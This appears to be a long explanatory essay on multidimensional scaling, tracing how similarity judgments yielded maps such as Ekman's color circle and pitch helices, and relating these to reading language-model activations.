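# What the psychological scaling of perception teaches about reading machine representations

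## How does a table of similarities become a map?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods that turn judgments of similarity into maps. Each item is a point on the map, and the distances between points match how different people judge the items to be, so colors that look alike lie close together. Psychologists developed the methods from the 1950s on to study perception, and sociologists, market researchers and statisticians later adopted them.

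Some of the maps have striking shapes. Colors fall on a circle, and several psychologists argued that musical pitches fall on a helix, a curve that climbs as it turns. Psychologists then spent decades disputing what such shapes show about the mind, and how much of a shape comes from the method used to draw it. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial intelligence models work internally, now face similar questions about the circles, arcs and helices they have found in the numbers that language models compute while processing text. Much of the older dispute depends on how psychologists made their maps.

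### Collecting the judgments

The table records similarity judgments, which are ratings, choices or confusions that show how alike two items are. In the simplest design, people rate every pair on a scale, as the psychologist Gösta Ekman's subjects did for 14 colors in 1954.

Mistakes can also measure similarity. In 1957 Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people who did not know the code, and asked whether the two signals in each pair were the same or different. Groenen and Borg (2013) use his data, now a classic example, to introduce the subject in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*. There are 36 signals, one for each letter and digit, and the similarity of a pair is the percentage of "same" answers. This percentage depended on the order in which the signals were played. For B and D, it was 31 percent in one order and 62 percent in the other.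 Listeners did not always recognize a repeated signal, either. When A was played twice, 92 percent of them answered "same", and when B was played twice, 84 percent did.

Other experimenters present three items and ask whether the first is more like the second or the third. Psychologists call this the method of triads, and computer scientists call each such question a triplet. According to *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019), the method's advantage is that the answers depend less on how each person converts an impression into a number. Two people who would rate the similarity of the same pair of colors as 7 and 4 can still agree on which of the two is closer to orange. But the method can require many questions. With 15 items there are 105 pairs, and Haghiri and colleagues estimate that putting all 105 in order takes about 700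 triplets. With 50 items it takes about 12,570. Newer algorithms build a two-dimensional map directly from an incomplete set of answers, which lowers the estimates to about 120 triplets for 15 items and 570 for 50.

Researchers can also derive similarities from other kinds of data. In *Multidimensional Scaling*, Groenen and van de Velden (2004) give the example of objects that people have rated on several attributes. Each object's ratings form a list of numbers, and the straight-line distance between two lists can replace a direct judgment of how different the objects are.

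Whatever the source, the result is a table with a row and a column for every item. Each cell holds a dissimilarity, which is a number for how unlike two items are. Similarity ratings and confusion rates are higher when two items are more alike, so the researcher has to convert them to dissimilarities. There are many ways to do that, and they give different results. Suppose three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting each from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which makes the second pair three times as dissimilar as the first. Dividing 1 by each gives 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which makes the second pair only twice as dissimilar as the first. Both methods put the three pairs in the same order.

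Distances have to meet stricter conditions than dissimilarities do. They obey the metric axioms:

- An item is at distance zero from itself, and at a distance greater than zero from every other item.
- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x.
- No detour is shorter than the direct way: the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This rule is the triangle inequality.

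Rothkopf's table breaks the first two rules. The usual remedy, which Groenen and Borg follow, is to ignore the diagonal, where each signal is compared with itself, and to average the two entries for each pair, which gives 46.5 percent for B and D. The difference between the two orders is treated as error, because no arrangement of points could reproduce it.

### Classical scaling

The psychologist Warren Torgerson developed the first fully workable method. In *Multidimensional Scaling*, Torgerson (1952) began by placing the differences between pairs of stimuli on a scale, much as earlier methods had placed single stimuli on a scale of loudness or weight. This gave a table of distances, which he turned into a map using the algebra now called classical scaling.

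It is easy to compute distances from coordinates, and classical scaling runs the computation backwards. The squared distance between two points i and j breaks up into three terms:

d²ᵢⱼ = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

The first two terms are the squared distances of each point from the origin. The last contains the scalar product, found by multiplying the two points' coordinates axis by axis and adding the results. If the researcher puts the origin at the center of all the points, double-centering removes the first two terms. To double-center the table, the researcher subtracts from each squared distance the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. Multiplying the results by −½ leaves a table of scalar products, from which the researcher can recover coordinates.

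Four items are enough to see it work. Let A, B, C and D stand in a ring, with neighbors at distance 1 and opposites at distance √2. The squared distances are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every row and every column averages 1, and so does the whole table. Double-centering therefore takes 1 from each cell, and multiplying by −½ gives:

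| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| B | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| C | −½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| D | 0 | −½ | 0 | ½ |

The last step is to find the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives the same list back, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). The other two eigenvalues are zero. The coordinates come from scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector gives the horizontal positions and the second gives the vertical ones, which puts A at (0.71, 0), B at (0, 0.71), C at (−0.71, 0) and D at (0, −0.71). These points form a square standing on one corner, with sides of 1 and diagonals of √2, as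 in the table.

The two eigenvalues are equal, so the data don't favor these two axes over others in the same plane. The lists (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are also eigenvectors, and they give the same square resting on a side.

Groenen and Borg note that tables of real data almost never match a set of straight-line distances exactly, so a map usually involves some compromise. Suppose that opposite points in the example were 2 apart, so that each distance counted the steps around the ring. The new table would satisfy all the metric axioms, yet no arrangement of points would fit it, in any number of dimensions. If A and C are 2 apart, and B and D are each 1 from both, then B and D must both sit at the midpoint between A and C. But the table puts B and D 2 apart. In the algebra, this conflict appears as a negative eigenvalue. The four eigenvalues are now 2, 2, 0 and −1, and −1 has no real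 square root to supply coordinates. Classical scaling keeps the largest positive eigenvalues and drops the rest, which here gives a square whose diagonals are correct at 2 but whose sides are 1.41 instead of 1.

### Shepard, Kruskal and the use of order alone

Psychologists face a more basic difficulty. Classical scaling squares, averages and subtracts the judgments, but nobody has shown that a rating of 8 represents twice the difference of a rating of 4. Before 1962, researchers chose a formula to convert their data into distances and then ran classical scaling on the result, so a wrong formula produced a wrong map.

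Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped the formula. He assumed only that the more dissimilar two items were judged to be, the farther apart their points should lie. Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* describes his procedure, which started in a space with one dimension fewer than there are items, where any ranking can be satisfied exactly. Shepard's program then repeatedly adjusted the points to flatten the arrangement while preserving the order of the distances as well as it could. It first reached a stable arrangement on March 17, 1961, and he published the method the following year. In both versions of the ring, neighbors are closer than opposites, so they are the same table to a method that uses only order, and a square fits both perfectly.

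Shepard had not stated exactly what quantity his program was making as small as possible. Joseph Kruskal, a mathematician at the same laboratory, supplied that in 1964 and turned the procedure into a problem of statistical fitting. The result is nonmetric MDS, which many authors call ordinal MDS. Kruskal's measure of misfit is stress:

stress = √( Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

Both sums run over all pairs of items. The dᵢⱼ are the distances in the current map. The d̂ᵢⱼ, called disparities, are the values that fit those distances most closely while keeping the order of the judgments. Stress is zero when the map has every pair in the right order. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances prevents the program from lowering stress simply by shrinking the map to a point.

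The disparities come from a procedure called monotone regression. Say the judgments rank three pairs from most to least alike, and the current map has them at distances 1.0, 1.6 and 1.2. The last two are in the wrong order. Monotone regression replaces them with their average, so the disparities are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4. The squared misfits add up to 0.08 and the squared distances to 5, which makes the stress about 0.13. This calculation uses only the ranking of the dissimilarities. Kruskal measured the misfit in units of map distance because measuring it in units of dissimilarity would have required the arithmetic on judgments that the method was meant to avoid.

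The program then finds the best disparities for the current points, holds those disparities fixed, and moves each point a little in the direction that lowers the stress. It repeats these two steps until the stress stops falling. Monotone regression always finds the best disparities for a given map, but the search for the map itself can stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a quite different one would fit better. Haghiri and colleagues warn that such a stopping point can be arbitrarily far from the best. Classical scaling avoids this problem because its algebra leads directly to the best solution.

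The method gives a two-dimensional map of the Morse signals with a stress of 0.18. The signals run from short to long along one diagonal, and dashes outnumber dots toward the top. Neither pattern is easy to see in a table of 36 rows and 36 columns. Stress values should be compared with care because some authors leave out the square root, which would make this value about 0.03.

A single number also doesn't show which pairs fit badly. To see this, researchers draw a Shepard diagram, a plot with one dot for each pair of items. A dot's horizontal position is the pair's dissimilarity in the data, and its vertical position is the pair's distance in the map. A line through the disparities climbs from left to right, in steps if the method used only order, and the vertical gap between a dot and the line is the error for that pair. Groenen and van de Velden draw two such diagrams for a table of color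 ratings. When they required map distances to be proportional to the ratings, the errors had one sign for small dissimilarities and the opposite sign for large ones, which suggested that a straight line was the wrong shape. When they required only the right order, this pattern disappeared. A nearly flat line is a bad sign, because pairs with very different ratings end up at much the same distance.

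Shepard originally wanted to find the curve in the diagram. He wanted to know how a learned response to one stimulus weakens as the stimulus changes, but nobody could plot that without knowing how far apart the stimuli were for the person perceiving them. Nonmetric MDS estimates the distances and the curve together.

Discarding the sizes of the dissimilarities gives a method so much freedom that it can fit the noise in one set of data. Groenen and Borg report that metric versions, which keep the sizes, later regained much of their popularity. Metric maps are often simpler to read and more consistent when someone repeats the study.

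### How much the order fixes

A ranking of similarities does not determine a map when there are only a few items. If all we know about A, B, C and D is that neighbors are more alike than opposites, they could be the corners of a square, or of a rectangle one unit wide and ten units long. The rectangle's diagonals are 10.05 units, still longer than its long sides.

A ranking of distances quickly constrains the map more tightly as items are added, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of points. A flat map of 14 items has 28 coordinates and 91 distances, and a full ranking of those distances provides 4,095 comparisons between them. With 50 items, there are 100 coordinates and almost 750,000 comparisons. Each comparison rules out some arrangements, and the arrangements that satisfy all of them look more and more alike as items are added.

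In the limit only one shape survives. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding*, prove this for items that fill a region of space, following an idealization that Shepard introduced in 1966. Imagine moving every point of the region to a new place in a space of the same dimension, without changing the answer to any question of the form "is x nearer to y or to z?" Such a move cannot tear the region apart, and it must send midpoints to midpoints. Together these two facts keep straight lines straight and evenly divided. Points that were equally far from x must also stay equally far from it, so the move cannot stretch one direction more than another. All that remains is what geometers call a similarity transformation. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, writes it as

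f(x) = λR(x) + b

where R rotates or reflects the map, b shifts it, and λ enlarges or shrinks it. Exact distances would fix the scale as well. They would also do so for any number of items, whereas a ranking pins the shape down only as the number grows, as Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, point out. Two laboratories can therefore publish maps that are mirror images of each other, at different sizes and tilted by different angles, and be in complete agreement.

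The condition that the items fill a region matters when they lie along a curve instead. If the curve is an arc no longer than half a circle, the straight-line distance between two items always grows with the length of arc between them, so the distances have the same ranking as they would if the arc were straightened. No method that uses order alone can distinguish the bent version from the straight one. For items on a sphere, Coda and Arias-Castro prove that the order of similarities does fix the arrangement in the limit, up to rotation and reflection, but they assume that the map must also lie on a sphere.

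### Layers and activations

A researcher studying a language model starts with the points. The model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a series of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer computes a new list for every token, using that token's old list and the lists of the tokens before it. The model derives its prediction from the lists that leave the last layer. The list that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the activation is a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

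To see how a model represents the days of the week, a researcher can feed it seven sentences that differ only in the day and record the activation at the same layer each time. This gives seven points with known coordinates. A common next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points spread out most and plots the points along the first two or three. According to Groenen and Borg, John Gower showed in 1966 that running classical scaling on the straight-line distances between the rows of a data table gives the same picture as running PCA on the table. A PCA plot of activations is therefore an MDS map based on straight-line distance, though researchers often don't treat that distance as a choice.

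Psychologists and interpretability researchers face opposite problems. In the distance model of similarity that Groenen and Borg describe, people compare items in a psychological space that the observer, and perhaps the people themselves, cannot see, so MDS has to infer that space from their judgments. Those judgments are behavior, so whatever distances they reflect had some effect on what people did. An interpretability researcher can read every coordinate of an activation directly but may not know which distances affect what the model does next. Suppose an activation had two numbers, and the later layers used only the second. The points (0, 0) and (10, 0) would then lead to the same output, while (0, 0) and (0, 1) might lead to different ones, even though the first pair is ten times as far apart.

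## How was the color circle recovered from judgments?

Isaac Newton drew the colors in a circle in his *Opticks* of 1704. He had used a prism to spread sunlight into a band running from red to violet, and he joined the ends of the band so that he could use the circle to predict the color of mixed lights. He placed a weight on the circle for each light in the mixture and found their center of gravity. The nearer this point was to the middle, the whiter the mixture. He divided the circle into seven unequal segments, sized by the intervals of a musical scale.

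Newton's rule describes what happens when lights combine. It does not imply that colors close together on his circle look alike, and the physics of light gives no reason to join the ends of the spectrum. A pure spectral color has a single wavelength, measured in nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter), and wavelengths run along a line from violet at the short end to red at the long end. Using Ekman's 1954 ratings, psychologists recovered a circle from people's judgments alone.

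### Ekman's fourteen colors

Ekman's colors were spectral, running from violet at 434 nm to red at 674 nm. His 31 observers gave each pair a rating from 0, for no similarity, to 4, for identical, as de Leeuw and Mair (2011) describe in *Multidimensional Scaling Using Majorization*. Averaging the ratings, dividing by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a dissimilarity between 0 and 1 for each of the 91 pairs. Groenen and van de Velden print the whole table. Here are some of the values for the colors at the two ends:

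| Compared with (nm) | 445 | 472 | 504 | 537 | 584 | 610 | 628 | 651 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet, 434 nm | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Red, 674 nm | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

As wavelength increases from violet, the colors look less and less like violet until yellow, at 584 nm. Beyond yellow they look more like violet again, and the dissimilarity between violet and red is 0.84. If the colors lay along a line in order of wavelength, violet and red would be the most distant pair, but 54 of the other 90 pairs have a higher dissimilarity.

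So the line has to bend until its ends approach each other, but they do not meet. The dissimilarity between red and violet is larger than that between any two neighbors in the spectrum, which is at most 0.67 (between 555 and 584 nm). Purples would fill the gap, but Ekman's set had none, because purple is a mixture of light from both ends of the spectrum and no single wavelength produces it. These 14 colors are therefore not enough to tell a closed circle from a bent line.

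### From factor analysis to a flat map

Ekman did not find the circle himself. He used factor analysis, a technique that psychologists had developed to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. He treated the similarity of two colors like the correlation between two tests, and he needed more than two dimensions to account for the table. Four of his colors are enough to see why:

| | Violet (434) | Green (504) | Yellow (584) | Red (674) |
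|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet (434) | – | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Green (504) | 0.94 | – | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Yellow (584) | 0.98 | 0.86 | – | 0.77 |
| Red (674) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 | – |

Subtracting these numbers from 1 gives similarities between 0.01 and 0.23. Factor analysis treats a correlation as a scalar product, and two directions whose scalar product is near zero are almost at right angles. A plane can contain at most two directions at right angles to each other, so factor analysis needs more than two dimensions to represent four colors that look almost nothing alike.

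Shepard reanalyzed the ratings with his nonmetric program. In the second part of *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962), he first tested the program on artificial data. He took known arrangements of points and distorted the distances between them with monotone transformations, which change the sizes of numbers but keep their order. The program recovered the original arrangement whichever transformation he used. He then applied it to data from real experiments, including Ekman's, for which it produced a two-dimensional map with the colors close to a circle and in order of wavelength.

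The same four colors show how order alone can give a flat map. From violet to green, yellow, red and back to violet, the dissimilarities between neighbors are 0.94, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84. The two opposite pairs, at 0.98 and 0.99, rank above all the neighboring ones, so a square satisfies the order.

Voteview's *The Color Circle*, a page on a political science website, reproduces two maps from a textbook by Borg and Groenen that show how close the full map is to a circle. The stress was 0.0316 when the program could place the 14 points anywhere in the plane, and 0.0374 when it had to keep them near a circle. A program can impose this constraint by adding an extra point for the center and penalizing any map in which the colors lie at unequal distances from it. De Leeuw and Mair also describe a more direct method, which moves the points onto a common circle after each round of adjustment and sets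 the radius to fit.

The small rise in stress is good evidence for the circle, because requiring the points to lie on one removes much of the map's freedom. Ignoring position, size and rotation, a flat map of 14 points takes 24 numbers to specify, but only 13 if the points all lie on a circle.

Ekman's 91 dissimilarities have only 47 different values, so the stress also depends on how the program treats ties. *Yet Another Smacof* (de Leeuw, 2025) compares several rules, and the stresses given here are the square roots of its figures, to match the scale used in this section. If pairs with equal ratings must have equal disparities, the stress is 0.032, which matches the free map above. If their disparities may differ, it is 0.023. A still looser rule requires only the averages of the tied groups to be in the right order. It brings the stress almost to zero but puts some individual pairs in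 the wrong order, so a very low stress can be the result of a permissive rule.

### Why the ratings do not work as distances

Ekman's ratings fit a flat map much less well when they are treated directly as distances, with a stress of 0.131 by de Leeuw's figures. That is still better than the 0.30 for the Morse code signals treated the same way. But the errors follow the pattern in Groenen and van de Velden's diagram of the same ratings, with similar colors too close together on the map and dissimilar ones too far apart.

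The four colors show the same pattern. Their ratings average 0.85 for the sides of the square and 0.985 for the diagonals, so the diagonals should be about 1.16 times as long as the sides, but in any square they are 1.41 times as long. The best compromise is a square with sides of 0.77 and diagonals of 1.10, which makes both diagonals too long and the sides too short on average.

A third dimension would remove this error. If violet and yellow sit about half a unit above green and red, the sides can all be 0.85 while both diagonals are 0.985. Extra dimensions also reduce the error for the whole table. In *Global Minima by Penalized Full-dimensional Scaling* (2024), the program starts with as many dimensions as it can use, then applies an increasing penalty to all but two of them. The stress for Ekman's colors is below 0.01 with no penalty and rises to 0.131 as the penalty reduces the map to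 two dimensions.

Cubing each dissimilarity before fitting the map preserves the order but spreads out the high values, so that 0.98 becomes 0.94 while 0.84 drops to 0.59. For the four colors, the diagonals now average 1.52 times the sides, slightly more than in a square, so raising two of the corners would make the fit worse. For all 14 colors the stress is 0.105, and *Convergence of SMACOF* (2024) notes that no map in any number of dimensions then fits better than the flat one. The extra dimensions in the uncubed data were compensating for nonlinearity in the rating scale.

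Nonmetric MDS removes the same errors without anyone having to choose the cube or another formula.

The bend probably comes from the top of the scale. Of Ekman's 91 dissimilarities, 47 are 0.90 or higher. In *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*, Bonnardel, Beniwal and colleagues (2015) quote an earlier researcher's observation that people find colors such as red and green "entirely different" and cannot easily grade differences that large. If so, ratings bunch near the maximum even for pairs at quite different distances on the map.

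### Colors away from the circle

Pure spectral lights include no pink, brown or gray, so they are only a small part of the colors people see. In the early twentieth century, the American painter Albert Munsell devised the Munsell system, an atlas of painted samples. It arranges colors by hue around a central axis, with saturation increasing outward from the axis and lightness increasing upward along it.

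In 1960 the Japanese psychologist Tarow Indow and his colleagues published two scaling studies of Munsell colors. Samples that varied in hue and saturation filled a flat map, with the grayish colors inside the vivid ones. When the samples also varied in lightness, the map needed a third dimension. A later experiment, *Multidimensional Scaling of Large Chromatic Differences by Normal and Color-Deficient Subjects*, also produced three dimensions. Fifteen people with normal color vision judged pairs of colors shown one after the other, and the researchers interpreted the map's axes as red–green, blue–yellow and white–black.

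The colors that people can see therefore fill a solid, and Ekman's circle is a path through it. An experimenter gets a circle by choosing samples that differ mainly in hue. Bonnardel and colleagues deliberately chose two such rings from the Natural Color System, a different atlas, with 21 vivid colors in one and 21 pale colors in the other. Unlike Ekman's set, these rings included purples.

The 77 observers, design students in India, saw 70 triads from each ring and picked the color in each triad that was least like the other two. Each of the 210 possible pairs in a ring appeared in exactly one triad. The resulting maps were ovals with the hues in the right order, except that two neighboring yellow-oranges were swapped in the pale set. The samples form similar ovals in CIELAB, a standard coordinate system for color, so the elongation came largely from the choice of samples.

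The spacing between neighboring hues was harder to recover than their order. The gaps on the map correlated with the gaps in CIELAB at 0.67 for the pale colors and 0.40 for the vivid colors, and the correlation for the vivid colors was not statistically significant. One possible reason is the ceiling on judged differences, since fewer pairs of pale colors are different enough to reach it.

Lighting can also change the shape. Tokunaga and Logvinenko, in *Hue manifold*, found that papers of various hues formed a circle under even lighting. Under varied lighting, the same papers formed a two-dimensional surface resembling a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The map therefore depends on the viewing conditions as well as the papers.

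### What the circle explains about color

The map shows that violet looks more like red than like yellow, and that the colors least like red are greens from the middle of the spectrum. A list of wavelengths doesn't show these relations. MDS builds the map from the judgments alone, and the researcher adds the wavelengths afterward as labels.

The circle also appears when flicker rather than wavelength produces the colors. In *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers*, people compared colors like those on Benham's disk, a black-and-white pattern that looks faintly colored when it spins. The maps for six observers with normal color vision resembled the hue circle.

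People's similarity judgments can produce the circle even when they aren't looking at any colors. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rank the similarities of nine hues from their names alone. The rankings gave Newton's circle for everyone with any color vision, including color-blind people whose circle collapsed along the red–green direction when they saw the colors.

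Izmailov and Sokolov (1992) taught three people arbitrary three-letter names for 20 colors, then had them rate the differences between the colors from the names alone. After a little training, the names formed four clusters: violets, blues, greens, and a group running from yellow to red. After more training, they formed the full circle. A circle of judgments can therefore come from memory or knowledge of colors, so finding one does not show that people were looking at the colors during the task.

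The circle also does not show how color vision works, because it is compatible with both of the main nineteenth-century theories. Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz explained color vision by three kinds of receptor, while Ewald Hering proposed opposed pairs such as red against green. Three receptors supply three numbers, and so do two opposed pairs together with lightness. Under either theory, equally light colors can be described with two numbers and so placed on a flat map. Since MDS leaves the map's rotation open, the circle alone also cannot show that red–green is a special direction.

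Evidence about the eye and brain has since supported parts of both theories. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) describe how three classes of cone cells absorb light and other cells in the retina then compare the cones' signals in opposed channels. Later mechanisms combine those channels and determine how colors look, but researchers still debate how many of these later mechanisms there are and what they do.

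Shepard later argued in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (1994) that natural light varies in three main ways, and that a three-dimensional representation of color lets the visual system cancel those variations, so an object appears the same color as the light changes. This would explain why evolution favored three dimensions, but it doesn't identify which cells cancel the variations, and neither can similarity ratings.

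## Is musical pitch a line, a helix or something else?

The frequencies of sound run along a line, as the wavelengths of light do. Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and a tone sounds higher as its frequency increases. Psychologists call how high a tone sounds its pitch height. Yet musicians use the same letter for notes far apart on the line. The notes at 220, 440 and 880 Hz, for example, are all A. Each doubling of frequency is an octave, and octave equivalence is the tendency to hear notes an octave apart as versions of the same note. A note's position within the octave is its pitch class, or chroma. Western music divides the octave into 12 equal steps, called semitones, each of which raises the frequency by about 6 percent.

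In 1846 the German mathematician Moritz Drobisch proposed representing both properties by winding the line of pitch into a helix, with one full turn per octave. Height increases along the helix, and notes of the same pitch class lie directly above one another.

### When an octave is closer than a tritone

If p is a tone's pitch in semitones, its position on the helix is

x = r cos(30°·p), y = r sin(30°·p), z = h·p

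where r is the radius of the helix and h is how far it rises per semitone. Twelve steps of 30° make a full turn. The straight-line distance d between two tones that are n semitones apart is then given by

d² = 4r² sin²(15°·n) + h²n²

The first term comes from the circle and the second from the climb. For an octave the first term is zero, so the distance is 12h. A tritone is six semitones, half an octave, so its two tones are on opposite sides of the helix and the squared distance between them is 4r² + 36h².

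Here are some distances for helices that rise 1 unit per semitone:

| Interval | Semitones | Radius 0 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semitone | 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Tritone | 6 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 24.7 |
| Major seventh | 11 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Octave | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

A helix with a radius of 0 is a line. If we measure the radius in units of the helix's rise per semitone, the octave is closer to the starting note than the tritone is once the radius passes 5.2, but it stays farther away than the major seventh until the radius reaches about 9.3. So we can't predict from Drobisch's helix which of these intervals has the more similar-sounding notes until somebody measures its radius.

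### Tones that rise forever

Shrinking h to zero would flatten the helix into a circle. Shepard found a way to do this with sound in *Circularity in Judgments of Relative Pitch* (1964). Each of his computer-generated tones had ten components an octave apart, so that a C contained Cs from the bottom of the musical range to the top. The middle components were the loudest, and those at either end were too faint to hear. To get from C to C sharp, Shepard raised every component by a semitone but kept the same loudness pattern, which made the top components a little quieter and the bottom ones a little louder. After 12 steps, each component has taken the place of the one above it, and the tone is the same as at the start. If the 12 tones repeat in a loop, the scale seems to climb forever.

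Shepard's listeners heard these tones in pairs and judged whether the pitch went up or down. When the tones were close together on the circle, listeners heard the pitch move the shorter way around. When the tones were half an octave apart, listeners answered "up" and "down" equally often on average. No line can represent these judgments, because listeners heard each tone as higher than the one before it on the circle, and the first as higher than the last.

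The circular judgments of Shepard's tones are weaker evidence for octave equivalence than they seem. A listener could follow each component to the nearest component of the next tone without hearing anything special about octaves. The French composer Jean-Claude Risset made glides that seem endless from components that were not an octave apart. Edward Burns later tested spacings from 6 to 16 semitones between components and found essentially no difference in how circular the judgments were. The circle may therefore come from the way Shepard built his tones.

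Weakening a note's odd-numbered harmonics also changes its height without changing its pitch class, and the effect suggests that the helix leaves something out. Harmonics are components at whole-number multiples of a note's lowest frequency, and most musical notes have them. A note at 440 Hz has harmonics at 440, 880, 1,320, 1,760 Hz and so on. Removing the odd-numbered ones leaves 880, 1,760, 2,640 Hz and so on, which are the harmonics of the A an octave higher. Roy Patterson and his colleagues weakened the odd harmonics by different amounts and asked listeners which octave they heard. At a reduction of 27 decibels, listeners chose the higher octave, and at smaller reductions their average answer fell between the two. These tones would fit on a cylinder but not on the helix, because they move straight up from one turn to the next, where the helix has no points.

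### What musical training changes

Many musical traditions use the octave, but Wagner, Sturdy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information* that experimenters have found octave equivalence difficult to demonstrate. One possible reason is that isolated laboratory tones don't sound much like music. In 1979 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl and Shepard gave listeners a musical context by playing the first seven notes of a C major scale, without the final C, before a single "probe" tone. Listeners rated how well the probe completed the scale. The probes covered the octave from one C to the next in semitones. Some scales rose toward the high C and others fell toward the low one.

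The listeners with the most musical training gave high ratings to both Cs, whichever one the scale had been approaching. They rated the other notes of the scale next highest and the notes outside it lowest. Those with the least training judged mainly by pitch height and preferred probes close to the last note they had heard, so after a rising scale they rated the high C well and the low C poorly. A group with intermediate training fell between the two. The same sounds therefore produced something close to a line for the least trained listeners and strong octave equivalence for the most trained.

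In 1979, Krumhansl also scaled tones within a key. She established C major with a scale or chord, then played two tones and asked musically trained listeners how similar the first was to the second in that key. The resulting map was a cone, with the notes of the C major chord (C, E and G) close together near the tip. The other notes of the scale were farther from the tip, and the notes outside the scale were farther still. Pitch height ran around the cone.

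Krumhansl's cone is incompatible with any regular helix. C and G are seven semitones apart, and so are C sharp and G sharp. Distance on a regular helix depends only on the number of semitones, so the two distances are equal. On the cone, the first pair is closer because C and G both belong to the chord that defines the key.

### From one helix to five dimensions

In *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, Shepard (1982) kept the regularity and added dimensions. He argued that a line can explain why tones of similar frequency sound alike, but not why tones separated by certain larger intervals also sound alike when people hear them as music. A simple helix accounts for the similarity between tones an octave apart. He used a double helix to include the fifth, an interval of seven semitones.

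The double helix depends on the circle of fifths. Going up from C by fifths and ignoring octaves gives G, D, A, E and so on through all 12 pitch classes, then back to C. If the tones are arranged around this circle instead, while still rising with pitch height, each semitone turns the helix by 210° rather than 30°, so neighboring semitones land on almost opposite sides. Tones two semitones apart are only 60° apart around the circle, so the tones form two intertwined strands, one with C, D, E, F sharp, G sharp and A sharp, and the other with the remaining six.

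With a radius of 8 and a rise of 1 per semitone, the double helix puts tones a fifth apart at a distance of 8.1, compared with 17.0 on the simple helix. But it also moves neighboring semitones from 4.3 apart to 15.5. Using both circles at once is a compromise between the two:

d² = 4r² sin²(15°·n) + 4s² sin²(105°·n) + h²n²

Here s is the radius of the circle of fifths. Each circle needs two dimensions, so without height the tones lie on a torus in four dimensions, where notes an octave apart share a point. Height adds a fifth dimension that separates them.

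Listeners' ratings support parts of this structure. In the probe-tone experiment, trained listeners treated the two Cs as nearly equivalent and rated G as a good fit for the key of C. But the regular shape comes mainly from an argument about symmetry. People recognize a tune that starts on a different note if the intervals stay the same. Chew (2007) quotes Shepard's conclusion that a mental representation of pitch must have "great regularity, symmetry, and transformational invariance". Raising every tone by a semitone should therefore move the whole shape onto itself without stretching it.

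This requirement rules out most shapes before anyone collects a rating. In three dimensions, the only curves that can slide along themselves in this way are straight lines, circles and helices. In higher dimensions, the curve can also combine several circles, with or without a line. Ratings can still show which circles are needed and how large they should be, but they aren't independent evidence that the shape is regular.

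In 1982 Krumhansl and Edward Kessler published a related map of the 24 major and minor keys, which combines data with an assumed symmetry. They collected probe-tone ratings for major and minor contexts, shifted them to get a set for every key, and correlated the sets. Scaling the correlations gave a torus, and Shepard pointed out that one of his own maps has the same structure. The ratings determined which keys were close. The even spacing came from the shifting, which assumes that all major keys share one pattern of ratings and all minor keys share another.

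Krumhansl's cone remains a problem for Shepard's approach. One possible defense is that the regular shape describes what a listener knows about pitch in general, and that a key emphasizes one part of it, as C major emphasizes seven notes that are neighbors on the circle of fifths. But then a map made from judgments within a key shows the effect of the key as well as the general structure.

### Half as high, or the same tune

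The best-known scale that places pitch on a line is the mel scale. The psychologist Stanley Stevens and his colleagues created it in 1937 by asking listeners to adjust one pure tone, which has a single frequency, until it sounded half as high as another. Octaves differ in size on this scale. By a widely used formula, the octave from 110 to 220 Hz spans about 144 mels, and the octave from 880 to 1,760 Hz spans about 499. A helix with one turn per octave would therefore have to rise more steeply at higher pitches if its height were measured in mels.

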